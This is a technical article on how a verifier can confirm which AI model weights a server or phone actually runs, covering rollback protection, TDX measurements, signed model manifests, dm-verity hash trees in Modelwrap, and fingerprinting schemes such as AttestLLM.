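Suppose version 6 of a verifier has a bug that lets a crafted file pass, and version 7 fixes it. The signature on version 6 is still valid, so secure boot will accept it if an attacker reinstalls it. The same attack works on a phone's whole operating system. An attacker whose exploit would not survive a restart can use it to install an older version of Android with a known bug, then exploit that bug after the restart to gain permanent access.

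The usual defense is to record the newest version number in tamper-evident storage and refuse to start anything older. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* requires this for Android's own partitions. According to a comment in the project's source code, the bootloader is expected to do the same for pvmfw.

VMs were harder to protect. Up to Android 14, pvmfw recorded the exact hash of the guest image in an encrypted file the first time a VM started, and refused to start that VM with any other image. This blocked older versions of the image, but also newer ones. Updating the image required clearing the record, after which the VM got new secrets and lost access to its old data.

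The Android Open Source Project's *Updatable VM* describes the replacement. On its first start, the VM generates a random secret and stores it in Secretkeeper, along with a policy based on the VM's DICE chain. Secretkeeper is a protected store that typically runs in TrustZone and has more privilege than any VM. To retrieve the secret, a VM must have the same signing authorities and modes as those recorded in the policy, and security versions at least as high. The policy is updated at each retrieval, so once version 7 has retrieved the secret, version 6 no longer can.

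The VM's messages to Secretkeeper pass through Android, which could try to answer in Secretkeeper's place. The VM therefore encrypts the messages and needs Secretkeeper's genuine public key. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Secretkeeper*, Android delivers this key, and pvmfw compares it with a copy that the bootloader placed in protected memory.

Secretkeeper protects the secret but does not stop the old program from running. When a guest relies on Secretkeeper, pvmfw requires only that the guest's version number is above zero, according to the source code for pvmfw's rollback checks (Android Open Source Project, 2024). Version 6 of the verifier could still start and approve the bad file, though without access to the stored secret. That is adequate for an app's private data, but a verifier's answer is also worth protecting. Either the verifier must need the secret to produce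 a usable answer, or whoever relies on the answer must check the version in the signed report. The same code has a stricter rule for the VM that handles remote attestation, which starts only if its version equals a number built into pvmfw. That rule would also suit a model verifier, but pvmfw would need an update with every verifier release.

Android also passes pvmfw a setting that controls whether to leave rollback protection to the guest. On a phone without Secretkeeper, a compromised Android could falsely report that the phone had it, start an old image with a known flaw, and steal the VM's secret. The Android Open Source Project's *Include defer_rbp in the hidden input of DICE* fixed this by adding the setting to the "hidden" part of the formula, so a false value gives the VM a different secret.

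### A server with Intel TDX

On the rented server, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) can protect a confidential virtual machine from the host. TDX encrypts the machine's memory and uses a small program, the TDX module, that runs between host and guest in its own processor mode. When the host creates a guest, the module hashes the guest's initial contents and stores the result in a register called MRTD, which software can read but not change. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes MRTD as covering the guest's initial configuration and its firmware.

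The kernel is usually loaded later, so MRTD does not cover it. TDX records later items in four other registers, the run-time measurement registers (RTMRs), which follow the extension rule above. The guest's firmware hashes each item before using it and adds the hash to one of these registers. The items include the kernel, the ramdisk, the command line, and the tables that describe the virtual hardware. Notes on this firmware from QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, also list settings received from the host among the measured inputs.

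The command line is text that the kernel reads as it starts. It can turn off protections or name the first program to run, and it often carries the root hash of the guest's disk. The host normally supplies it, so without a measurement, the hosting firm could start the genuine kernel and point it to a different disk with a different verifier. If the host boots a kernel directly, the firmware receives the command line along with the kernel and adds the command line's hash to a register before the kernel runs. A different root hash then gives a different register value. If the firm keeps the root hash but changes the disk, the kernel detects the mismatch when it reads the altered blocks.

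The run-time registers are only as reliable as the firmware that fills them. Malicious firmware could record the hash of the genuine kernel and start a different one. That firmware would still be detectable through MRTD, because the TDX module measures it first, so an appraiser has to check MRTD before relying on the other registers. The appraiser also needs to know what the approved firmware does. QEMU's notes describe a basic build that makes run-time measurement optional and still trusts the host, so a correct hash of that build would give the hospital little assurance.

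Cloud customers often cannot choose or build the firmware. KVM Forum's *Empowering confidential VMs in the cloud to use their own firmware* (2024) notes that the provider normally supplies it, which limits what customers can learn from its measurement. If the hospital's appraiser cannot reproduce the hash by building the firmware from source, it can tell whether the firmware has changed but not whether it was good to begin with. The talk proposed letting a confidential VM use its own firmware.

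A shorter chain leaves less to inspect. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, which runs the machine-learning program directly on minimal firmware, without Linux. The TDX module measures the firmware together with EVOLVE's monitor, and the firmware then measures the program.

TDX measures the guest but does not block it from starting. Either a secure boot system inside the guest must do that, or an outside party must withhold something the guest needs, such as the key to its disk.

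AMD's counterpart, SEV-SNP, also hashes the guest's initial state, but it has no run-time registers. A virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records measurements on PCs, can replace them. On AMD machines, the Coconut-SVSM project runs one inside the guest, at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system. KVM Forum's *Coconut-SVSM* (2024) reported that this virtual TPM could not yet keep its state across restarts but was sufficient for measured boot. The developers were adding encrypted storage, partly to hold the settings that secure boot needs.

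Stored data is also vulnerable to being replaced with an older version. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) note that confidential VMs do not stop the host from returning a disk to an earlier state after a crash. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old copy was validly encrypted too. If a verifier on the rented server keeps its list of approved models on disk, the hosting firm could restore last year's list.

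### What the verifier must carry

As with Arm's realms, the boot chain does not cover the 140 GB of weights, which load after the guest starts. Putting them in the guest's initial memory would slow startup, and every new model would change the hash that identifies the firmware. DICE offers a way around this, because Google allows the previous stage to measure the root hash of a hash tree when a program is too large to hash in full, provided that something checks each piece as it loads.

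Microdroid's file-sharing system, AuthFS, lets a program in the protected VM verify files that Android holds. When the program requests part of a file from Android, AuthFS checks that part against a hash tree whose root hash it already has. Android can withhold the file but cannot change it without detection. For models, the measured code must likewise contain both a routine that checks the weights and the reference value it uses.

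If the routine gets the reference value from the host, the hosting firm can supply an altered model along with its hash, and the check will pass with correct boot measurements. If the image contains the right value but no routine that uses it, any weights will load. The routine must also refuse to run the model after a mismatch. The hospital can learn from boot measurements which program started but not what the program later found, so it has to know from the code that a failed check would have prevented any answer.

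The reference value can be outside the program, for example on the kernel command line, as long as a measurement covers it. TDX also has a 48-byte field called MROWNERCONFIG, which the Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes as unchangeable and typically used to identify a particular workload. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes long, so the field could hold the hash of a model's manifest. The host chooses the field's value when it creates the guest, so the appraiser would have to compare it with the expected value.

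| Item | Hash that covers it | What computes the hash |
|---|---|---|
| Phone: pvmfw and hypervisor | Code hash in the phone maker's last DICE certificate | Bootloader |
| Phone: guest kernel and ramdisk | Signed hashes attached to the kernel; code hash in the next DICE certificate | pvmfw |
| Server: guest firmware and initial configuration | MRTD | TDX module |
| Server: kernel, ramdisk and command line | Run-time measurement registers | Guest firmware |
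| Model verifier and its reference value | Hash of the image that contains them, or the root hash of their disk | The stage that loads the image or disk |
| Model weights | Reference value carried by the verifier | Model verifier |

A built-in hash ties each verifier image to one revision of one model, so every new revision needs a new image and every appraiser needs the new measurement. A verifier that carried the model maker's public key instead could accept new models without being changed, but it would also accept the 8-billion-weight model and last year's release unless it had a rule about which model and version to accept. A fixed rule can be part of the measured image, but a minimum version that rises over time needs storage that the host cannot roll back. A phone with Secretkeeper has such storage, but the host can roll back a confidential VM's ordinary disk. The built-in hash is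 therefore the safer choice for the rented server, though it means more work with each release.

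## How can a verifier check hundreds of gigabytes?

The hash built into a verifier ultimately comes from the model's publisher. Many publishers post a checksum beside the download. NIM, NVIDIA's software for serving models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums. This catches broken transfers, but not an attacker who replaces both the files and the checksums. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking who published the files as a separate step that users must carry out themselves.

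### Signed manifests and public logs

The main standard for that step is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed manifest like the one in *BadEngram*. The manifest covers every file in the model's directory, including the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into numbered fragments. The signature goes into a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

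The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises against signing each file separately. Users would have to fetch and check dozens of signatures, and files from different releases could be mixed together, each with a valid signature. Signing a manifest of all the files instead means users check only one signature. The signing tool can also split very large files into pieces (1 GB by default) and hash each piece separately.

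A maker can sign with an ordinary private key, but anyone who steals that key can sign too. The OMS developers therefore recommend Sigstore, an open-source signing service that avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. Sigstore then records the signing in a transparency log, a public list where entries can be added but never changed. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the verification tool checks for proof that the signature is in the log, and makers should watch the log for signatures that someone else made in their name.

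If someone takes over the maker's account and signs a bad model, the log leaves public evidence but doesn't prevent the signing, and the evidence helps only if the maker checks the log. The log also discourages a maker from secretly signing a special version for one customer, provided the customer's verifier requires a log entry.

### Few machines check signatures yet

The OMS signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 1.1 that October. The project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, said in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (July 2026) that version 1.2 would follow soon and that version 2 was planned to collect all the signed statements about a model in one file. Each statement currently needs its own file, so a model that has gone through many rounds of training and conversion could need dozens of files.

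Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. The model repository Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on signing models automatically at upload.

Signature checking lags behind signing. Maruseac said that PyTorch and similar frameworks might in future verify a model before loading it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that publishers had begun to sign models, but checking on the servers that download them remained manual. For now, anyone who wants a model verifier to enforce signatures has to build that in.

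Instead of checking the maker's signature on the server, whoever builds the verifier's image can check it once on a machine they trust and put only the verified hash into the image. The verifier then needs no signing software or connection to Sigstore. This is useful in a locked-down environment because, as Kliukovkin notes, verifying a Sigstore signature without a long-lived key requires access to Sigstore's public services.

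### What to check besides the signature

Anyone can upload an altered copy of Meta's Llama model and sign it under their own name, and the signature will be valid. Maruseac mentions that several accounts on Hugging Face publish Llama models, including Meta's own and some run by security researchers who want to show that a familiar name proves nothing. The verifier therefore needs to know in advance whose signature to expect. Sigstore's tool has no default signer, and IBM's instructions tell users to name both the IBM account that signed the model and the IBM service that authenticates that account. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signer against a policy before checking the files, which also avoids hashing 140 GB if the policy rejects the signer.

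The expected signer does not have to be the model's maker. NVIDIA signs the copy of Llama in its catalogue, so the signature shows what NVIDIA published. A user who wants to know whether NVIDIA's copy matches Meta's release needs other evidence.

The verifier must also distinguish between versions from the same trusted signer. In NVIDIA's instructions for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the user must find a version tag inside the serving software before downloading the matching signature. The example tag is "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that an earlier release lacked the fix. An attacker who controls the storage could supply that earlier release with its signature. Kliukovkin's proposed design for KServe, a widely used platform for serving models, therefore requires the signed statement to name the expected model and, where possible, the version. It can also require one exact hash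 of the manifest, which rules out every other release.

Even an exact hash doesn't show whether the maker has since withdrawn the release, because the old signature stays valid and its log entry stays in place. Kliukovkin leaves this question open. If the verifier has a built-in hash, the people who appraise its reports can stop accepting that verifier's measurement once the maker withdraws the model. They can also require recent confirmation that a release is still current. Tinfoil, a company that serves open-weight models from confidential virtual machines, does something similar for its server software. Tinfoil's *Overview* describes a beta feature that by default rejects release evidence more than seven days old. The customer's own computer applies this limit. A verifier on the rented server would have more trouble doing so, because the host usually supplies the time.

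The check also has to cover every file. Someone who swaps the tokenizer can make the model read different words from the ones the user typed, without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tests an attack through wrapper templates and metadata files. Signing only the weights did not stop it, because the signature did not cover the altered files. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would stop it, but the paper reports that open repositories rarely do this because developers treat templates and settings as freely editable.

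Files added after signing are also dangerous. A loader may find a second set of weights in another format and load it instead of the signed set. Version 1.1 of the signing tool added an option to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. This helps developers who keep notes in the same folder, but a verifier that protects a server should leave it off.

Finally, the verifier must refuse the model whenever the check doesn't finish. An attacker who controls the disk can delete the signature, so Kliukovkin's design treats a missing signature or a crashed checker as a mismatch. The attacker can then easily stop the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the right trade-off. This rule is easy to implement incorrectly. Sigstore's *Releases* records a bug in version 1.0 of the signing tool's command line. When verification failed, the command also printed that it had passed, and it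 reported success to the program that called it. A server that relied on that report would have loaded the altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Hashing 140 GB in one pass

A verifier can hash a model of this size with little added time by doing it while the model downloads. Kliukovkin measured this with test files of 2, 14 and 140 GB on a cloud machine with 32 GB of memory. Downloading the largest took about 37 minutes. Computing a SHA-256 hash as the data arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash much faster than the data came in. Hashing in a separate pass after the download added 53.4%, or almost 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything back from disk. For the 14 GB files, which fit in memory, the separate pass added only 7%.

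Spoczynski and Melara are less optimistic about hashing on the main processor. They point out that hashing time grows in proportion to the model's size, and that the largest models now exceed 1 TB and need a new hash after every modification. They propose hashing on the accelerator instead. Judging by Kliukovkin's numbers, this seems unnecessary for a single download over an ordinary connection.

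A single pass can't detect changes made to the files afterwards. Once the verifier has hashed the download, the files go to a disk, and the program that runs the model reads them from there. Kliukovkin's design assumes that the operator and the machine can be trusted. He acknowledges that another program with access to the same storage could change the files after the check, and that a model server that restarts on its own reuses the stored files without checking them again.

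Operators also have a strong reason to keep files for a long time. In the same tests, a server that already held the 140 GB model was ready in 11.7 seconds, while one that had to fetch it again from storage took 40.7 minutes. (The test program itself was tiny, so these figures leave out the time to load real weights into an accelerator.)

The hosting firm owns the rented server's disk, so the hospital can't make Kliukovkin's assumption. Loading the model from a checked copy in protected memory would stop anyone from swapping the model after the check, but the server would need 140 GB of spare memory just for loading. The alternative is to check each small piece of the model every time the server reads it from the disk.

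### A hash tree for 34 million blocks

An ordinary file hash is impractical for checking small pieces, because the verifier must hash the whole file to confirm any part of it. If the loader reads 4 KB from the middle of a 5 GB file, the verifier has to read all 5 GB to confirm those 4 KB. The signing tool's 1 GB pieces reduce this work, but not enough.

The verifier could instead keep a separate hash for every 4 KB block. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, and the model has about 34.2 million blocks, so the list would take about 1.1 GB of protected memory. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the verifier keep the list on the untrusted disk.

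The tree is built from the bottom up. A 4 KB node has room for exactly 128 hashes of 32 bytes. The program that builds the tree hashes all the data blocks and packs the hashes into nodes, 128 at a time. Then it hashes those nodes, packs the results into a smaller set of nodes, and repeats this until one node remains. For 140 GB, with each division rounded up, the numbers are:

| Level | Hashes to store | Nodes of 4 KB |
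|---|---|---|
| 1 (just above the data) | 34,179,688 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 (top) | 17 | 1 |

The hash of the top node is the root hash. The tree has 269,134 nodes, which take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size. The verifier has to protect only the 32-byte root hash.

To check a block, the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the level 1 node above it. That node also came from the untrusted disk, so the verifier hashes the node and compares the result with the entry at level 2, and so on up to the root hash. If the hosting firm changes one weight, the block's hash no longer matches its entry. If the firm also changes the entry, the hash of the node that contains it no longer matches the level above. The firm could recompute every node up to the top, but the new root hash would differ from the one the verifier holds, which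 the firm can't change.

| Method | Hashes kept in protected memory | Data to hash before trusting one 4 KB block |
|---|---|---|
| One hash per file, 28 files of 5 GB | About 1 KB | 5 GB |
| One hash per 1 GB piece | About 4.5 KB | 1 GB |
| One hash per 4 KB block, as a plain list | About 1.1 GB | 4 KB |
| Hash tree | 32 bytes | At most 20 KB |

The 20 KB consists of the block and one node from each of the four levels. The verifier rarely needs all of it, because neighbouring blocks share nodes and the verifier can keep nodes it has already checked in protected memory. Loading the whole model then means hashing about 141 GB instead of 140 GB.

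### dm-verity

Linux already includes a tool for this, dm-verity, which Android uses for the system partition, as described earlier. It sits between the disk and the file system and checks blocks as the kernel reads them. If a block doesn't match, the read fails, and the program that requested the data gets an error instead of the altered bytes. The program works with dm-verity without modification.

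The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* says the root hash must come from a trusted source, because nothing above it in the tree can confirm it. It also lists settings that weaken the check. With "ignore_corruption", the kernel logs a bad block but still allows the read. With "check_at_most_once", the kernel verifies each data block only the first time it reads it. This saves work on slow devices but misses changes made after that first read, so a hosting firm could supply the right block once and an altered one the next time. An appraiser therefore needs to know which settings the system uses, even if the root hash is correct.

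By default, the kernel caches checked data in its own memory and reuses it without hashing it again. The host could alter that memory on an ordinary server, but not in a confidential virtual machine. If the kernel discards the data and later reads it from disk again, dm-verity rechecks it.

A related feature, fs-verity, builds a tree for each file instead of for a whole disk. It would suit a machine where models share a disk with files that change. But a disk-wide tree also covers file names and folders, so nobody can add an extra file or swap two existing ones.

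### Modelwrap, from download to loading

Tinfoil (2026) combined these parts in Modelwrap, an open-source tool it published in February 2026 and described again in an updated account in June. The company rents out open-weight models and wants customers to be able to confirm that it serves the weights it advertises. In Modelwrap, dm-verity inside the guest's kernel is the model verifier, and the root hash is the reference value.

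Modelwrap takes a model's name on Hugging Face and a commit hash, which identifies one exact revision. It downloads that revision, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard folder structure. It then packs them into a disk image with EROFS, a read-only Linux file system. Finally, it builds the hash tree, attaches it to the image and publishes the root hash.

Anyone who repeats these steps should get the same root hash, which lets outsiders link this 32-byte value to a particular public model. A newer version of the packing software might arrange the same files differently and produce a different hash. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the documentation for a July release, explains that the tool therefore runs inside a fixed container with fixed versions of its main components. dm-verity also mixes an extra value, called a salt, into every hash. A random salt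 would change the root hash with each build, so Modelwrap computes the salt from the model's name and revision.

When Tinfoil starts a server, it puts the root hash on the kernel's measured command line, which commits the machine to one set of weights before it reads any of them. Only the command line and the attached disk differ between models, so the same virtual machine image can serve many models. A new model release therefore doesn't require a new image, which removes much of the extra work of building the hash into the image.

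The guest then attaches the model's disk through dm-verity. The disk's header gives the size of the data and other details, but the host could have written anything there, so the July release ignores it. The release instead takes the data's size from the measured configuration and recomputes the salt from the model's measured name. An unmodified copy of the open-source server vLLM then runs the model, reading the weights as it would from any disk.

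Suppose the hosting firm waits until the machine has started and sent its report, then replaces the disk's contents with the quantized model. This swap would defeat a one-time signature check, but here the next read returns a block whose hash doesn't match the tree, and vLLM gets an error. Even a complete, valid image of the quantized model would fail, unless the firm restarted the machine with a different root hash, which would change the measurements.

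Hugging Face's checksums can't expose a bad revision that an attacker uploaded through a stolen account. If the model's maker publishes an OMS signature, someone can check the downloaded files against it before building the image. OMS hashes files and dm-verity hashes the blocks of a disk image, so the signature can't be compared directly with the root hash. The reproducible build connects them, because rebuilding the image from the signed files produces the same root hash.

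### Build and loading times

Tinfoil timed the build on models of different sizes. Gemma 3 270M, at 549 MB, took 5 seconds. GPT-OSS-120B, at 183 GB, took 4 minutes 5 seconds, and Kimi K2, at 554 GB, took 13 minutes 25 seconds. The two large models were processed at roughly 0.7 GB a second, so the 140 GB model would take a little over 3 minutes. The builder does this once per release. The tree added about 0.8% to the image in each case, consistent with the calculation above.

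The slowdown occurs during loading. On fast solid-state drives, reading all the files for the first time took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it. Kliukovkin's figure was less than 0.1%, but his data arrived at only about 63 MB a second, which left the processor plenty of time to hash. A fast drive can deliver several gigabytes a second, and hashing then probably becomes the bottleneck. At 5 GB a second, the 140 GB model would load in 28 seconds without checks, and in about 50 seconds with them if the 80% slowdown held. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to speed up these first reads by roughly 35%.

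Most servers load a model once and then run it for days or weeks, so a delay of this size is easy to accept. It matters more to an operator who starts and stops servers all day to follow demand. Once the weights are in the accelerator's memory, dm-verity doesn't slow the model down, but it also no longer protects the weights. Their integrity then depends on whatever protects that memory.

### Private weights

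A company can commit to secret weights by running Modelwrap on its own folder and publishing only the root hash. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash. If the company also wants to hide the weights from Tinfoil, it can encrypt the image and release the key only to a machine that has proved what software it runs. The machine decrypts each block and then checks it against the hash tree.

Outsiders can verify much less when the model is private. They can't build the image themselves to learn which weights the root hash stands for, as they could with a public model, so they can only compare one hash with another. A hospital could confirm that it gets the same model as every other customer, and that the model it tested in March is still in use in June. If the hash changes, the hospital knows that something in the image changed, but it can't tell a corrected typo in a settings file from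 an entirely different set of weights.

The hospital can learn more if it trusts somebody who has seen the model. The Coalition for Secure AI describes signed claims of the form "model X has property P", where X is a hash and the signer vouches for the property. An independent laboratory could test the private model under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement that the model with this root hash reached a certain score on a medical exam. The hospital would compare the root hash in that statement with the one its server reports. The laboratory has to build the image from the weights it tested, or run its tests on a machine that reports the same root hash, because otherwise the company could give the laboratory a different model from the one it serves to the hospital.

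## Can a verifier recognise a model by its behaviour or a hidden mark?

A root hash changes completely when anything in the image changes, and people often change a model for good reasons. Quantization rounds every weight. Compiling a model for a particular chip rearranges the weights and merges operations. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, usually shifts every weight slightly. A phone maker may do all three before shipping a model, and the file will then no longer match the hash the original developer published.

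The simplest remedy is for the phone maker to sign a new hash of the finished file. If it prepares the model once and installs the same file on a million phones, each phone can check that its copy matches exactly. This doesn't work when each phone compiles or fine-tunes the model itself, because nobody knows the right hash in advance. It also doesn't help a customer who can't read the weights, and a small secure world would be far too slow to rehash 8 GB every few seconds while the model runs. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise a model by its answers to chosen inputs or by a mark hidden inside it.

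### Tying a compiled file to its source

Compiling a model for an accelerator can take hours, so operators store the compiled file and reuse it. Someone could then replace the stored file or confuse it with another. *Integrity verification of pre-compiled artificial intelligence model blobs using model signatures* (Nimmagadda, Vidiyala and Shanmugam, 2024) describes a quick check that Intel patented. Before compiling, the software lists the source model's layers in order and joins their types, settings and weights into one string. It hashes the string and writes the result into a metadata field of the compiled file. When an operator wants to reuse the file, the software recomputes the hash from the source model and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, it discards the compiled file and compiles the model again.

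The check never examines the compiled weights or code, so an attacker who can rewrite the file can change them and leave the field as it was. The patent calls the field read-only, but that doesn't stop someone who can replace the whole file.

The hash also leaves out most of the source model. To keep the string short, the method described in the patent's 2021 application includes only the first and last weight in each channel of large operations. If each channel has 4,096 weights, the string covers about 0.05% of them, and an attacker could change the rest without changing the hash. The method is useful for catching accidents, such as a renamed file or a compiled file that belongs to another model.

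To guard against an attacker, whoever compiles the model could sign a statement pairing the exact hash of the source files with that of the compiled file. The model verifier would hash the compiled file as usual, and the statement would link it to the maker's release. Customers would have to trust the signer to have compiled the model honestly. If the compiler always produces the same output from the same source files, they could instead check by compiling the model themselves, just as they can rebuild Modelwrap's disk images.

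### Inputs that react to changed weights

Testing a model on ordinary inputs is a poor way to find tampering. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies people correctly unless they are wearing a particular pair of glasses, in which case it always reports the same wrong person. A customer who doesn't know about the glasses could test thousands of photographs without noticing the tampering.

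He and colleagues compute special test inputs instead. Let f(W, x) be the model's outputs for weights W and input x. If an attacker adds a small change Δw to the weights, the outputs change by roughly the derivative ∂f/∂W multiplied by Δw. The customer doesn't know Δw in advance, so the best choice is an input that makes the derivative as large as possible:

v = argmax ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖², taken over inputs x.

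The search starts from a natural photograph and changes it only slightly, so that the cloud provider can't tell a test from normal use. One such input isn't enough, because some neurons output zero for it, and the weights applied to those zeros have no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generate many inputs and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. In their tests on small image models, fewer than ten inputs detected over 99% of the attacks, even when the provider returned only the most likely label.

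Intel has applied for a patent on a similar test inside a TEE. Its application 18/676,413, *Methods and Apparatus to Verify the Integrity of a Model*, appeared in October 2024, according to Trea's list of one inventor's patents, *Scott Constable*. The Daily Upside's *Intel Patent Could Help Build Security Trust in Enterprise AI* describes an offline phase before deployment, when someone runs inputs that "excite" the model's neurons and stores the outputs. In the online phase, the TEE runs the same inputs through the deployed model and compares the results with the stored ones. It also probes the layers one at a time, which should expose changes that later layers would mask. According to the application's abstract, the apparatus first checks a security manifest before deciding whether to load the model into memory.

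A related patent application, *Neural Flow Attestation*, also records how activity passes through the layers for each test input. If the deployed model's activity differs too much from the record, the operator withdraws the model from users.

Unlike a hash, test inputs test the software and the accelerator as well as the file. If faulty code runs the right weights, the answers may be wrong even though the hash is correct. But test inputs are a much weaker check of the weights themselves. Ten inputs with 1,000 output values each put 10,000 conditions on Δw, the change to the weights. A model with 8 billion weights can therefore still be changed in billions of independent ways that, to a first approximation, don't affect any of the test answers. An attacker who knows the inputs can look for a harmful change among these, so the inputs have to stay secret.

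He and colleagues also computed sensitivity only for the weights in the last layer, because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer. An attacker who knows this can change other layers instead. If the TEE can hold the whole model, as it apparently does in Intel's design, it can also hash the model. The test inputs are then useful mainly when nobody knows the right hash, or as an extra check on the software that runs the model.

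### When the same model gives different numbers

Large language models make the comparison harder because the same request can give slightly different results each time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different graphics cards. A comparison strict enough to catch small changes would therefore raise false alarms, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the question as a statistical test, with some chance of a false alarm and some chance of a missed change.

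Chauvin and colleagues designed such a test for customers who can only send requests. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each of the top candidates for that token. They do this ten times with the original model and ten times with the one under test, average each token's log probability within each group, and compute the mean difference between the groups. To check whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly shuffle the 20 results into two random groups. If very few of these splits give a difference as large as the real one, they conclude that the model has changed.

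The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. Averaged over all the alterations, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. For this method and two others, the hardest changes to detect came from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights.

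Hourly tests of one service would cost an outsider about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for over four months. But the test needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them. The test also responds to software or hardware changes, so a positive result doesn't prove that anyone changed the weights.

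A verifier on the same machine as the model may not need a statistical test. Most software for running models gives identical results for an identical batch, so the verifier could probably require an exact match with the stored answers. It would have to send its test inputs with no other requests in the batch, on the same software and hardware that produced those answers.

### DeepAttest's fingerprint

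A device maker can also hide a mark in the weights and have the verifier look for it. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed this to stop customers from running unauthorised models on a maker's hardware. The maker chooses a string of bits, called a fingerprint, for each device. It then adjusts the model using an extra training penalty that pushes selected weights into a pattern encoding those bits. Many settings of a large network's weights work about equally well, so the model can carry the fingerprint with little loss of accuracy. The device's TEE stores the secret keys needed to read the fingerprint.

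On the device, the TEE copies the marked weights into protected memory and extracts the bits. The model may run only if every bit matches. The TEE doesn't need to load the other weights, which was important because Intel's SGX then offered 128 MB of protected memory, too little even for ResNet-101, a 189 MB image classifier. The check can run again when the operating system reports a change to the weights' memory. A secure timer can also start the check, in case the operating system is corrupt.

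The TEE reads only the marked weights, so an attacker who knows where they are can change any of the others without affecting the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues store the weights in shuffled order to make the marked ones harder to find, but the others remain unchecked.

### AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models with billions of weights and puts a mark in every layer. It is meant to let device makers stop resellers and others in the supply chain from replacing the installed model.

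Before shipping, the maker measures how strongly each layer activates on sample text. Layers with the highest peaks get the fewest bits, because changes there do the most harm to the model's quality. The average is 20 bits per layer. The maker then adjusts each layer so that a secret input produces an output that encodes the layer's bits. For layer i, it minimises

|WMᵢ(M′ᵢ(Aᵢ₋₁)) − Bᵢ| + α‖M′ᵢ − Mᵢ‖².

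Here Mᵢ is the original layer, M′ᵢ the marked layer, Aᵢ₋₁ the secret input, WMᵢ a secret matrix that converts the layer's output into bits, and Bᵢ the bits the conversion should produce. The second term keeps the marked layer close to the original. Quantization rounds the weights, which damages the mark, so the maker repeats the adjustment afterwards.

On the device, the model runs in ordinary memory while the verifier runs in one of Android's protected VMs. By default, the verifier checks the model after every 100 tokens of output. It chooses a few layers at random, and the system copies them into protected memory. The verifier has stored the input that each layer needs, so it can check layer 20 without running the 19 before it. It passes the stored inputs through the chosen layers and decodes the bits. If any bit is wrong, the verifier stops the model and resets the device. A trusted timer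 also stops the model if the main system doesn't deliver the layers in time.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families, at 4 and 8 bits per weight. They used an Arm board with 16 GB of memory and gave the protected VM 512 MB. Every layer of the marked models passed, and no layer of the unmarked models did. The marks hardly affected accuracy. The checks slowed text generation by 9.3% at 4 bits and 8.3% at 8 bits, and increased energy use by about 7%.

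By comparison, loading the model into the TEE one segment at a time and running it there made generation 473% slower at 4 bits and 626% slower at 8 bits. TZ-LLM and FlexServe avoid most of that slowdown, although they ran on different hardware, so the figures aren't directly comparable. On a phone that can support such a design, running the model outside the TEE and repeatedly checking it no longer seems clearly better than running it inside.

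### How many rounds it takes to find one altered layer

Repeated checks can catch changes made after loading, but how soon they do so depends on how many layers each round covers. Suppose a model has n layers, the verifier checks k of them at random, and an attacker has altered one. The chance that a round includes the altered layer is k/n, and the chance that r independent rounds all miss it is

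(1 − k/n)ʳ.

For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, n is 32 and k is 4, so each round finds the altered layer with probability 1/8. For a 99% chance of detection, (7/8)ʳ must be at most 0.01. This requires r ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.875 ≈ 34.5, or 35 rounds. With one round every 100 tokens, the model would produce 3,500 tokens, the length of a long article, before the chance of detection reached 99%.

When an attacker alters several layers, AttestLLM's general formula gives much faster detection:

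| Altered layers out of 32 | Chance of detection in one round | Rounds for 99% detection | Chance of escaping ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 35 | 26% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 17 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 43.1% | 9 | 0.36% |

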